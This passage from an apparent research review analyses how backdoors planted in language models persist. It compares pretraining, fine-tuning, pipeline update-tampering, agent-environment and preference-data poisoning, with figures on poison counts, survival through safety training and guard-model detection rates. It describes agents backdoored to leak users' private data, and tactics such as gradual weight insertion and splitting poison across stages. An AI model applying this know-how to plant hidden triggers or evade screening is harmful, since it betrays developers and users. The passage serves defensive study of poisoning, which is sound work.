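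Three of these schedules produced the backdoors described earlier, which started at nearly 100% ASR but faded at different speeds, with two of the curves crossing. All three had the same trigger, target behaviour and starting model.

When curves cross, the ranking depends on when the experimenter stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two backdoors both start at 100%:

| Clean training steps | ASR of backdoor A | ASR of backdoor B |
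|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 60% | 85% |
| 3,000 | 50% | 30% |

Backdoor B looks more persistent after 500 steps (R = 0.85, against 0.60 for A), but backdoor A looks more persistent after 3,000 steps (0.50, against 0.30 for B). An experiment should therefore measure the whole curve of R against steps, or fix the stopping point before anyone sees the results.

This variation arose within a single channel, as it did in the Sleeper Agents replication. A difference between channels would have to be larger than this variation to count as an effect of the channel.

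The evidence is limited because the later training was ordinary pretraining rather than safety training. The models may also have seen different numbers of poisoned samples, since the researchers poisoned each model until its success rate levelled off.

The researchers also tested the effect of timing by giving Pythia the same poisoned data about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and just before the end. With the learning rate held constant, the backdoor formed equally easily at all three points. This suggests that training on more clean text beforehand does not protect a model. The experiment does not show whether an early backdoor, which has to survive more training, lasts as long as a late one.

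Poisoning also made the model somewhat more likely to react to phrases that resembled the trigger. Further pretraining on clean data quickly removed most of these false triggers, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A backdoor planted early could therefore become harder to notice before safety training begins. To keep the stealth budget fair, experimenters should measure false triggers in every channel just before safety training, rather than right after insertion.

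### The fine-tuning runs

In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. As in pretraining, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the language-switching backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to pass 80% ASR, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it from the highest to the lowest value tested more than quadrupled the number of poisoned examples needed. Because pretraining and fine-tuning normally use different learning rates, using the same number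 of poisoned examples in each would not make the comparison fair.

The number of poisoned examples needed also varies widely between behaviours and set-ups. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden tool calls, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No backdoor reached 90% ASR with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common at around 1,000 examples, and near that number the outcome depended on the random seed.

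In that study, the number of poisoned examples had more influence on attack success, while the share of clean data had more influence on false triggers, because clean examples kept the model from showing the behaviour without the trigger. If an experimenter controls only one of these quantities, the other may differ between channels.

Souly and colleagues also changed the order of the fine-tuning data. When the poisoned examples came first, ASR fell to nearly zero after 100,000 harmless examples, no matter how many poisoned examples the Llama model had seen.

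These results cannot show whether corpus-poisoned backdoors are more durable than fine-tuned ones, even though both experiments come from the same paper. The Pythia backdoors appeared much more durable, fading slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining. At 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, that is about 1.7 million clean passages, or 3.6 billion tokens. But the two experiments used different models, target behaviours, learning rates and kinds of clean training. The Llama backdoor also had to override the model's training to refuse harmful requests, whereas Pythia had no training against writing German.

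### Simulated alignment

An appendix to the paper comes closer to such a ranking, because it uses the same target behaviour for both channels. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor from Pythia models that had learned to switch language during pretraining, and from GPT-3.5 models that had learned it during fine-tuning, using what they called simulated alignment.

These experiments used German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones. The alignment data taught the models to answer in English even when the user asked in German, much as safety training teaches a model to give a harmless answer to a harmful request.

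| | Pythia | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion channel | Pretraining text | Fine-tuning data |
| Alignment examples | 2,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| ASR afterwards | Almost 0% | Below 30% after 100 examples, but not zero |

In Pythia, the result was the same whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions on 52,000 ordinary examples. At face value, the fine-tuned backdoor was slightly more persistent, the opposite of what the clean-training results seemed to suggest. But the models again differed in size and ability, and the researchers did not know how OpenAI's service fine-tunes models. They thought it probably changes only a small number of weights, which might make a backdoor easier to remove.

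Simulated alignment also countered the target behaviour unusually directly, by training the models on its exact opposite, although without the trigger. Ordinary safety training does not similarly train models against gibberish, because its prompts do not normally provoke any. This may help explain why gibberish persisted through safety training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, while language switching nearly vanished here.

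Souly and colleagues were somewhat inconsistent about what the appendix shows. In their review of related work, they wrote that their pretraining backdoors do not persist through post-training. In the main discussion, they wrote that they had not assessed whether backdoors survive realistic safety training and called earlier findings inconclusive. The second, more cautious statement fits the evidence better, because 2,000 examples aimed at one behaviour are a poor substitute for the long and varied training of a commercial model.

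Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers could get better evidence by adding harmless backdoors to the text of a large pretraining run, at several doses, and testing which ones still work after the model has finished its normal training.

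## Update tampering: federated learning and a distributed fine-tuning run

Attackers who poison pretraining text or fine-tuning data can influence a model only through the examples it learns from. A dishonest participant in a shared training run can directly change the updates that training produces. In one well-studied setting, an attacker with poisoned data can achieve any lasting effect that an attacker with false gradients can, even though changing the updates looks much more powerful.

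This bears on persistence because safety training starts from a model's weights, however they were produced. The channel can therefore affect persistence only if it leads to different weights, so it helps to know when one channel can reach weights that another cannot.

### When poisoned data can do the work of false gradients

Most of the theory concerns federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. A central server sends out the current model, each participant computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates. Researchers call a participant "Byzantine" if it may send the server anything.

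Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, studied a personalised version, where each participant n also keeps a local model θₙ suited to its own data Dₙ. Training looks for the local models and the shared model ρ that minimise

Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σₙ R(ρ, θₙ)

The loss Lₙ measures how badly a local model fits its owner's data. R is a penalty for differing from the shared model, for example λ‖ρ − θₙ‖², where λ sets how heavily the difference counts. In each round, a participant receives ρ, updates its local model and returns the gradient of the penalty with respect to ρ. For the squared penalty, this is

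gₙ = 2λ(ρ − θₙ)

The server adds up these gradients and moves ρ a small step in the opposite direction.

A dishonest participant can invent its data and follow the rules (data poisoning), use any local model it chooses, regardless of its data (a model attack), or send any gradient it likes (a gradient attack). By the theorem, some gradient attack can steer the shared model to a given target model if and only if some poisoned dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker wants.

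The theorem assumes that each loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. It also assumes that the learning rate is constant and that the false gradients settle to a fixed value. Finally, the system must satisfy a form of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. This means that a participant who supplies enough honest data, generated from a model it prefers, will very probably get back a local model close to that one, whatever the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet this condition.

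The proof uses the model attack as a bridge. Suppose that the false gradients settle at g∞ and the shared model at ρ∞. The attacker looks for a local model that would produce the same gradient honestly. With the squared penalty, solving g∞ = 2λ(ρ∞ − θ) gives

θ = ρ∞ − g∞ / 2λ

The attacker then uses this model to label a large number of random inputs and submits them as its data. The PAC guarantee that helps honest participants also applies to this data, so training recovers a local model close to θ. Honest computation turns that model into a gradient close to g∞, and the shared model ends up near ρ∞. The other direction is easier, because a poisoned dataset leads to some local model, and the attacker could send the gradients that this model produces.

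A one-dimensional example shows the idea without the local models. Let the model be a single number w, let a participant's data be a single label y, and let the loss be ½(w − y)². The gradient is w − y, so an attacker who wants the gradient g can choose the label

y = w − g

If w is 3 and the attacker wants a gradient of −5, a label of 8 produces it.

That label works only while w is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on this gradient alone moves w to 3.5, where the same label gives a gradient of −4.5. An attacker who has to fix the data in advance therefore cannot copy an arbitrary sequence of gradients, but can match the value at which w settles under that sequence. Suppose nine honest participants each have the label 0 and the attacker wants w to end at 1. When w is 1, the honest gradients add up to 9, so the attacker needs a gradient of −9, which takes a label of 10. The average of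 the ten labels is then 1, so w settles there.

Attacks that are equivalent in outcome can differ in how easy they are to detect. A label of 10 stands out among nine zeros, and if the server rejected labels above 1, the poisoner could move w no further than 0.1. Farhadkhani and colleagues found the same problem in linear regression. A single poisoned data point can steer the shared model to any target, but the point must be larger when there are more participants, and with enough of them a basic outlier test could flag it. The attacker could instead use many points of ordinary size, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of participants.

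Their experiment on handwritten digits also depended on whether the poisoned images had to use valid pixel values. Against 60,000 honest images, 2,000 poisoned ones with pixel values outside the range of a real image made the shared model label every digit as the next one up. Poisoned images with valid values worked equally well, but far more of them were needed.

### Why the theorem does not cover language models

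Deep neural networks generally fail the PAC condition. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, so many different sets of weights fit the same data equally well, and no amount of data singles out one of them. Farhadkhani and colleagues make an exception for training only a network's last layer. Even then, their method of constructing the poisoned data requires the attacker to find inputs that produce a particular internal representation.

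Text adds a difficulty of its own, because tokens are discrete. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the usual loss is the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. Write p for the list of probabilities and e for a list with 1 at the position of the actual next token and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output scores is then p − e. For an invented vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the attacker has three choices:

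| Token that the attacker places next | Gradient |
|---|---|
| First | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| Second | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) |
| Third | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) |

Averaging over many examples with the same preceding text gives only mixtures of these three, so every entry stays between −1 and 1. A participant who sends gradients directly could send (5, −5, 0). A poisoner can also vary the preceding text, which changes the probabilities and the way the gradient passes back through the layers. But there may be no document that produces the gradient they want for billions of weights at once.

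The third difference is that a language-model run usually trains one shared model, with no local models and no guarantee that each participant's data will have its intended effect. The theorem also describes where training eventually settles, but developers stop a run after a planned number of steps, so the order of the data can affect the result. It did when Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned fine-tuning examples first.

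Even with convex losses, the two kinds of attack are not equally harmful in every respect. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how much a trained model's loss can change when a single honest example changes. The more it can change, the weaker the guarantee that the model will do as well on new data as on its training data. They assumed a server that discards outlying updates, with f dishonest participants out of n. Poisoned data add an instability that grows like

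f / (n − f)

while false gradients, once at least a third of the participants are dishonest, add one that grows at least as fast as

√( f / (n − 2f) )

Raising the number of dishonest participants from 10 to 14 out of 30 multiplies the first expression by 1.75 and the second by about 2.6. As the dishonest share approaches half, the first approaches 1 and the second grows without limit.

This does not contradict the equivalence theorem. The attacker in Boudou and colleagues' proof watches the other participants' messages and abruptly changes its own when it notices a small difference. The equivalence theorem excludes such attacks by requiring the gradients to settle, and a poisoner who has committed to a dataset cannot react like this. It is uncertain how much the result matters in practice, because Boudou and colleagues have no comparably strong lower bound for cases where fewer than a third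 of the participants are dishonest.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) ran the closest thing to a matched test for neural networks in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. They noted that attackers who tamper with gradients can usually adapt at every training step, while poisoners prepare their data once, so they let both attackers adapt at every step. They also gave both the same share of each batch. The poisoner searched for images whose gradients came as close as possible to the false gradients.

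Both attackers tried to ruin an image classifier's accuracy, and the outcome depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With plain gradient descent, three of four runs diverged when poisoned images made up 1% of each batch. With Adam, which rescales gradients, false gradients at 1% cut accuracy to about 10%, no better than chance. Poisoned images at 20% left accuracy with Adam above 61%, compared with 67% without an attack.

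Poisoned data can sometimes match false gradients in a neural network, but not reliably, even when the poisoner has unrealistic freedom to rewrite its data at every step. The result for Adam is more relevant here because developers commonly train language models with Adam or a close variant. However, these results concern ruining a model, and an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor while keeping ordinary performance intact may have less use for extreme gradients.

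### Federated experiments with both attacks

Researchers had already compared the two attacks in federated learning, mostly on small image and text models. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) used both attacks to insert the same backdoors, which made a classifier mislabel unusual inputs. In one image task, the model learned to label photographs of a particular airline's planes as trucks.

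In the main tests of defences, the attacker took part in one in every ten rounds. Each round of the image task had ten participants, so the attacker supplied one in every hundred updates with either method. With data poisoning, it trained normally on a mixture of clean and mislabelled examples. With update tampering, it could send back any model but kept it close to the shared one.

The tampered updates got past every defence the researchers tried. On the image task, data poisoning failed against Krum and Multi-Krum, which keep only the updates closest to the others, but succeeded against two other defences. When the task was to classify the sentiment of tweets, data poisoning got past Multi-Krum as well.

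Wang and colleagues matched the target behaviour, the model and the attacker's rate of participation, but not stealth. They limited the size of the tampered updates but not of the updates from data poisoning, and they attribute the failures of data poisoning to its large updates. A poisoner held to the same limit might also have passed the defences, perhaps with a weaker backdoor. The experiment included no later safety training, but the attack became less effective when honest participants held correctly labelled examples of the same unusual inputs. Safety training on triggered prompts would be expected to weaken a backdoor in a language model in a similar way.

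Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, looked at attacks that lower a model's accuracy across the board, without a backdoor. Their main figures use unequal shares of dishonest participants on purpose. To tamper with updates, an attacker has to break into the software on a participant's device, while a poisoner only has to feed the device bad data. They therefore assumed that a poisoner could control up to 0.1% of participants and a tamperer up to 0.01%. When the server simply averaged the updates, accuracy fell as follows:

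| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of participants | Update tampering, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Tampering did more damage than the other attack with a tenth as many dishonest participants. The difference mostly disappeared when the server used a defence. When 1% of participants were dishonest, each attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. This comparison uses equal shares of dishonest participants, but it cannot rank the attacks because both had almost no effect. Starting ASR likewise cannot rank backdoors that all start at 100%.

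The same share of participants could also hold different amounts of data. To find the most harm poisoning could do, Shejwalkar and colleagues gave dishonest participants up to 50,000 poisoned examples on CIFAR-10, where an honest participant had about 50. As with poisoned documents, the result of a comparison depends on which unit the experimenter equalises.

### A backdoor inserted through one block of a language model

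Ersoy and colleagues applied update tampering to a language model, then safety-trained the model. They used pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds a block of consecutive layers instead of a copy of the whole model, as in federated learning. Each participant passes activations forward to the next block and gradients back to the previous one.

In federated learning, the server dilutes each update by averaging it with others, and can look for updates that stand out. If only one participant in a distributed fine-tuning run holds a given block, there is no other copy to average or compare it with, so any change a dishonest participant makes to its weights goes directly into the finished model. Larger systems may be less exposed. *SENTINEL* (2026) covers pipelines in which several workers hold copies of each block. It passes the activations and gradients they exchange through verifying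 nodes, because existing systems don't check them.

Ersoy and colleagues' attacker changed the weights of its own block, then computed its activations and gradients from them in the normal way, without forging any messages. An earlier attack on pipeline training had corrupted the messages themselves, which damaged the model's general performance, so anyone watching the loss could notice it. A check designed to catch corrupted messages might not catch altered weights, though neither study tested this.

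The participants jointly fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, for 750 steps on conversations about finance. The model was split into four blocks of four layers each, and the attacker held the second block. Before the run, the attacker used a private copy of the model to work out a change to that block. The change was meant to make the model answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. During the run, the attacker gradually added this change to its block.

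The researchers tested the backdoored model on harmful requests held out of training, and a separate safety model judged whether each answer was unsafe. With the trigger, the backdoored model gave unsafe answers 94% of the time. A clean model, fine-tuned on the same finance data without an attack, did so 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning itself may have caused the clean model's unsafe answers, an effect known as safety alignment drift. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 74 of the 94 percentage points.

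All the participants' models then went through 500 steps of supervised training on safe answers to harmful requests. Afterwards, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of prompts. Taking 60% as the final figure, the simple measure of persistence is

R = 60 / 94 ≈ 0.64

Calculating R′, the measure that allows for the clean model's behaviour, also requires c₁, the clean model's rate of unsafe answers after safety training. If safety training reduced this rate to zero, R′ is 60/74, or about 0.81. If the rate stayed at 20%, R′ is 40/74, or about 0.54. So if safety training did not make the clean model less safe, about 54% to 81% of the backdoor's effect survived.

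The false trigger rate is harder to establish. According to the paper's abstract, the trigger reduced the share of safe answers from 80% to 6%, which suggests that the backdoored model answered about 20% of requests unsafely when the trigger was absent. The results section gives 20% as the clean model's rate of unsafe answers. Both may be true, since the attacker had trained its private copy to answer safely without the trigger.

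### Adding the change gradually or all at once

The most informative part of the experiment is a comparison with another run through the same channel, in which the attacker added the whole change at the start of fine-tuning instead of spreading it out. The model, the finance data, the prepared change and its total size were the same. Safety training erased the backdoor in this run.

The same change to the same weights can therefore produce a fragile or a durable backdoor, depending on how the change enters the run. A comparison of channels that included only one of the two versions could rank update tampering too low or too high.

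The reason the gradual version lasted is less clear. One confound is that the sudden change went through more ordinary fine-tuning before safety training began. As an invented example, suppose a run lasts 900 steps and ordinary fine-tuning halves whatever part of the change is present every 300 steps. A change made at the start would end at 12.5% of its original strength. The same change made in three equal parts, after 100, 200 and 300 steps, would end at about 20%, because each part had less time to fade.

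The confound was probably moderate, because the attacker finished adding the change well before the end of the run, and even the last part went through several hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning. The difference in exposure could still explain why one backdoor vanished while the other kept working on most prompts, since ASR need not fall in proportion to the strength of the change. If a backdoor stops working once its strength drops below some threshold, a small difference in fading could produce a large difference in ASR. A further run could add the whole change at once, at the average time of the gradual additions, so that both versions went through about the same amount of fine-tuning.

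The two backdoors may also have differed in starting strength. Ersoy and colleagues did not try to equalise their ASR before safety training. If the sudden change had already faded during fine-tuning, safety training would have had less to remove. Gradual insertion could also have given the other three blocks time to adjust to the altered one, making the behaviour depend on the whole model. Overlap between the backdoor's gradients and those of later training may matter too.

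The researchers also tried several schedules for the gradual change and presented the one that performed best during fine-tuning, but they had only one version of the sudden change. Some of the gap could therefore come from the unequal tuning. The same bias could easily enter a comparison of channels if a team spent weeks refining its own new attack but used the default settings for a competing attack from an earlier paper.

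### How far the result reaches

The experiment used one small model and one fine-tuning dataset. There is little reason to expect the same numbers elsewhere, because ASR varied so much between models of different sizes in Hu and colleagues' experiments with other backdoors. Ersoy and colleagues expect the attack to work during reinforcement learning too, but they tested only supervised fine-tuning.

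The safety training was also fairly gentle, with a learning rate a tenth of that used for the finance data. Backdoor removal in the Sleeper Agents replication was very sensitive to the learning rate, so the 60% might have been much lower after training at a higher rate. This weakens the comparison between the gradual and sudden changes less, because both went through the same safety training.

A subtler problem is that the safety data came from the same collection of harmful requests as the backdoor data. Each request has a safe answer and an unsafe one. The attacker had trained its private copy to give the unsafe answers when the trigger was present and the safe answers when it was absent. Safety training then reused the safe answers.

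This could have biased the result in either direction. The safety examples closely resembled the harmful requests the backdoor acted on, which might have made them unusually good at removing it. But the prepared change already favoured those safe answers when the trigger was absent. A model that gives the right answers has a low loss and small gradients, so safety training may have changed the weights that carried the backdoor very little. Testing with safety data from an unrelated source would help show which effect was stronger.

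The researchers called the attack stealthy because the loss on held-out finance conversations hardly changed, but they set no limit in advance on how much it could change. The loss on those conversations also could not show whether the model had become worse at other tasks or more willing to answer harmful requests in general.

This experiment may also not be a pure case of update tampering, because the backdoor came from fine-tuning data. The attacker trained a private copy of the model on poisoned examples, then tampered with the shared run by inserting only the resulting weight change.

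That mixture would make one direct comparison fairly easy. An experimenter could put the same poisoned examples into the finance data of an otherwise identical run and apply the same safety training afterwards. The poisoned data would affect all four blocks, while the attacker's change affected only the second, so a further run would have to confine its effect to that block. Ersoy and colleagues did not make this comparison.

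## Studies that vary the entry point

The attacker in Ersoy and colleagues' study could alter one block of a model but not the training data. Attackers have more options when a developer builds on other people's models and data. They could interfere when the developer downloads a base model, collects examples, fine-tunes on them or trains on preferences. Two studies insert one kind of malicious behaviour at several of these steps.

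Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways of inserting a backdoor into an AI agent. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned supervised fine-tuning data, preference data or both. The two studies seem to conflict on whether backdoors persist through training on clean data. Such training had almost no effect on the agents' backdoors in the first study, but nearly eliminated the backdoors inserted through fine-tuning in the second.

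### Three ways into an agent

Boisvert and colleagues used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves customers by calling tools, for example to look up an order. In WebArena, an agent carries out tasks on websites. The target behaviour was to send the user's private data to an attacker's server, and an attack counted as a success only if the agent used the attacker's address. The researchers also measured the task success rate, the share of tasks the agent completed.

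In direct data poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the recorded examples on which the developer fine-tunes the agent. In the second attack, the attacker releases a base model that already has a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data. The third, environment poisoning, requires no access to the dataset. Developers often train a smaller model on recordings of a strong "teacher" model working through tasks. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, the teacher follows them, and the recording of its mistake becomes training data.

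| Entry point | Test and model | Poisoned share | ASR | Task success | Task success before any fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning | τ-Bench retail, Qwen 7B | 5% | 99.7% | 35.4% | 22.6% |
| Direct poisoning | WebArena, Qwen 7B | 25% | 100% | 17.0% | 0.6% |
| Backdoored base model, then 1,000 clean examples | τ-Bench airline, Qwen 7B | 50% | 100% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Poisoned environment | τ-Bench retail, Qwen 7B | 5% | 100% | 43.8% | 22.6% |
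| Poisoned environment | WebArena, Llama 8B | 2.3% | 91.7% | 16.3% | 0.6% |

A developer who watched only task success would see an improvement in every case. A stricter check compares a poisoned agent with one fine-tuned only on clean data, which completed 41.7% of the retail tasks. The directly poisoned agent scored about 6 percentage points lower. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the gap could be chance or a real drop in performance. A stealth budget set in advance would have specified how large a drop the attacker was allowed to cause.

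The attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply once the number of poisoned examples passed a threshold. On τ-Bench, 40 examples gave an ASR of 0%, 80 gave 1%, and 100 gave 97%. On WebArena, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, and about 450 gave 99%. The threshold also depended on the model. With 200 examples, ASR was 47% in a 3-billion-parameter model but 99.7% in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

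Such a steep rise makes it hard to compare entry points at a single dose. Just below the threshold, 20 extra examples can turn a failed attack into a nearly perfect one, and well above it every attack scores close to 100%. Measuring ASR at several doses for each entry point would show whether some need more examples than others.

### Survival under clean training

To test a backdoored base model, Boisvert and colleagues took models they had poisoned directly at the highest rates and fine-tuned them again on clean data. On τ-Bench, they used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Of these, 70 came from airline tasks not used in testing, and the rest were general tool-use examples. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90%. On WebArena, the clean data came from the same source as the original training data, with the poisoned examples removed, and ASR stayed at 100%.

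The larger τ-Bench model had an ASR of 98.1% on airline tasks before clean training, so its persistence R was at least 0.92. The smaller model started at only 54.6% on the same tasks. If the 90% figure also applies to the smaller model, clean training raised its ASR, possibly because the clean examples made it better at airline tasks and so it reached the malicious tool call more often.

This clean training was light. The τ-Bench models trained for two passes over the data in batches of 32 (about 60 updates for the smallest set and 310 for the largest), at a tenth of the learning rate used to insert the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues trained backdoored coding agents for 3,000 updates on clean examples, which removed most of the attack success.

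Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model with 5% poisoned data. The agent trained on 200 clean retail tasks and earned a reward only for completing them. After three passes, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while ASR went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

The researchers explain that the reward did not penalise the backdoor, because an agent can leak data and still complete its task. The trigger's absence from training may matter more, as in *Sleeper Agents*, because a reward cannot penalise behaviour that never occurs during training.

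### What differed between the attacks

All three attacks insert the backdoor through fine-tuning examples, though the attacker's position in the supply chain varies. The backdoored base model is better understood as a test of whether a backdoor inserted by direct poisoning persists than as a separate method of insertion.

The poisoning rates also differed widely, from 2.3% in the poisoned web environment to 50% in the τ-Bench base model. On τ-Bench, the environment attack used 200 poisoned examples and the base-model attack used about 2,000. A backdoor learned from ten times as many examples may well be harder to remove, so the survival of the base-model backdoor doesn't show whether one from a poisoned environment would also survive.

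The tests of the base model used 25 airline tasks, while the other τ-Bench attacks used 115 retail tasks. Changing the domain alone can greatly change the ASR. The 7-billion-parameter model with 5% poisoned retail data had an ASR of 99.7% on retail tasks and 82.1% on airline tasks. In the 3-billion-parameter model, ASR fell from 47.0% on retail tasks to 1.0% on airline tasks.

The triggers also differed. Direct poisoning used harmless-looking text, while environment poisoning used the injected instruction itself, which some models obey without any backdoor. Before fine-tuning on the poisoned recordings, the student model followed that instruction 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. The rates after training were 100% and 92%, so training added only about 83 and 51 percentage points. Even within direct poisoning on WebArena, two triggers of equal length gave ASRs of 98.2% and 8.4%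 at the same dose.

The researchers also changed the target behaviour from leaking data to visiting an attacker's website. The attack success rate was then 69%, and task success fell to 5% because the visit diverted the agent from its task.

The two most closely matched experiments are direct poisoning and environment poisoning on τ-Bench. Both used 200 poisoned examples, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the retail tasks, and their attack success rates were 99.7% and 100%. With both rates at or near the maximum, the comparison cannot show which backdoor was stronger. The two models also did not go through the same later training. None of the experiments included safety training. The later training taught agents to use tools and complete tasks, so the experiments do not show what would happen if a developer trained the agents to protect users' data.

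### Screening the poisoned data

Boisvert and colleagues came closer to a common measure of stealth by running the same four guard models on both kinds of poisoned data. A guard model is a language model trained to flag unsafe content. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned examples flagged, followed by the share of clean examples flagged by mistake.

| Guard model | Direct, τ-Bench | Direct, WebArena | Environment, τ-Bench | Environment, WebArena |
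|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% / 0.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.2% / 0.6% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.5% / 9.3% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |

In most cases the guards caught almost nothing, or flagged clean data about as often as poisoned data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, for example, flagged the addresses and card numbers in ordinary customer-service conversations. AprielGuard was the exception: it caught 69.3% of the environment-poisoned web examples with no false alarms, but only 3.2% of the directly poisoned ones. The two attacks would therefore not fit the same stealth budget if the developer used AprielGuard on web data, although they would be about equally hard to find with three other guards.

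The researchers argue that filtering would not have stopped the environment attack. About 380 of the 1,242 poisoned web examples would remain after filtering, and 225 were enough to have some effect in direct poisoning. On τ-Bench, 158 of 200 would remain, and 100 were enough for an attack success rate of 97%. But these thresholds come from direct poisoning with a different trigger, and the researchers did not train an agent on the filtered data.

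When the base model was already backdoored, the developer had no poisoned dataset to screen, so Boisvert and colleagues used a detector that checks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. A stealth budget defined by dataset screening can't be applied to this attack, and one defined by the weights would need a detector that can distinguish attacks from harmless tasks.

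### Poisoning supervised data, preference data or both

Sanderson and colleagues kept more of their experiment fixed. In every run, the target behaviour was answering harmful requests, and in the main runs all the poison used the same trigger. They trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion.

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 24,500 supervised examples, 4,500 of which were refusals of harmful requests. They then trained it with either DPO or RLHF, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO for RLHF. To poison the supervised data, they replaced some refusals with harmful answers to triggered requests. To poison the preference data, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers on triggered prompts, which corrupted the reward model in the PPO runs.

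Before preference training, poisoning 2% of the refusals gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%, and the models still refused almost all requests without the trigger. Clean DPO and clean PPO each then reduced ASR to near zero at every model size. Even with 4% of the refusals poisoned, the smallest model had an ASR of 0% after clean DPO.

Swapping 1.5% of the preference pairs gave the smallest model an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.8%. Poisoning both stages, with 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs, gave an ASR of 100%. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5%, and conclude that splitting it works better than using it all in one stage.

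With PPO, backdooring the larger models required poisoning both the supervised data and the reward model's data. Corrupting 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect alone, but it was enough when the supervised data was also poisoned. The combination failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model even at 10%.

The researchers call the pattern a "single-attacker illusion", in which each attack looks negligible when tested alone. This fits PPO but describes DPO poorly, because preference poisoning alone reached 92.8% at 1.5% and 100% at 2%.

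### Recounting the budget

The two percentages refer to different datasets. The supervised percentage is a share of the 4,500 refusals, not of all 24,500 examples. The preference percentage is a share of a much larger public dataset, which Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, also used and whose size they give as 42,537 pairs. With ε₁ as the poisoned share of the refusals and ε₂ as the poisoned share of the preference pairs, the number of poisoned items is

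k = 4,500 ε₁ + 42,537 ε₂

One percent of the preference data is thus more than nine times as many items as one percent of the refusals.

| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned preference pairs | Sum of percentages | Poisoned items | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | 0 | 4% | 180 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5% (638) | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0 | 2% (851) | 2% | 851 | 100% |
| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (425) | 1.5% | about 448 | 100% |
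| 2% (90) | 0.5% (213) | 2.5% | 303 | 60.8% |

The budget was therefore not fixed, but the main comparison with preference poisoning still holds, because the split attack used about 30% fewer items than the preference-only attack and had a higher ASR. The gap is too large to come from the choice of test prompts, since the split attack succeeded on all 250 and the preference-only attack on 232 (92.8%). It could still reflect chance differences between training runs, because the comparison uses a single figure for each split in one small model.

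The split attack would also be slightly harder to find by random inspection. If a developer checked 100 random items from each dataset and recognised every poisoned item among them, the chance of finding at least one would be about 78% for the preference-only attack and 67% for the split attack.

The other half of the claim, that splitting beats poisoning only the supervised data, is less well supported. Matching the 638 poisoned preference pairs would require poisoning about 14% of the refusals, and the tests stopped at 4%. ASR was zero at every level tested, but Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, so a test with equal numbers might have come out differently.

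Sanderson and colleagues note that a budget of 2% and 0.5%, which is larger in percentage terms than the successful split, reached only 60.8%. Counting items also makes this result less puzzling, because the budget had only 303 poisoned items, compared with 448 in the successful split, and half as many poisoned preference pairs.

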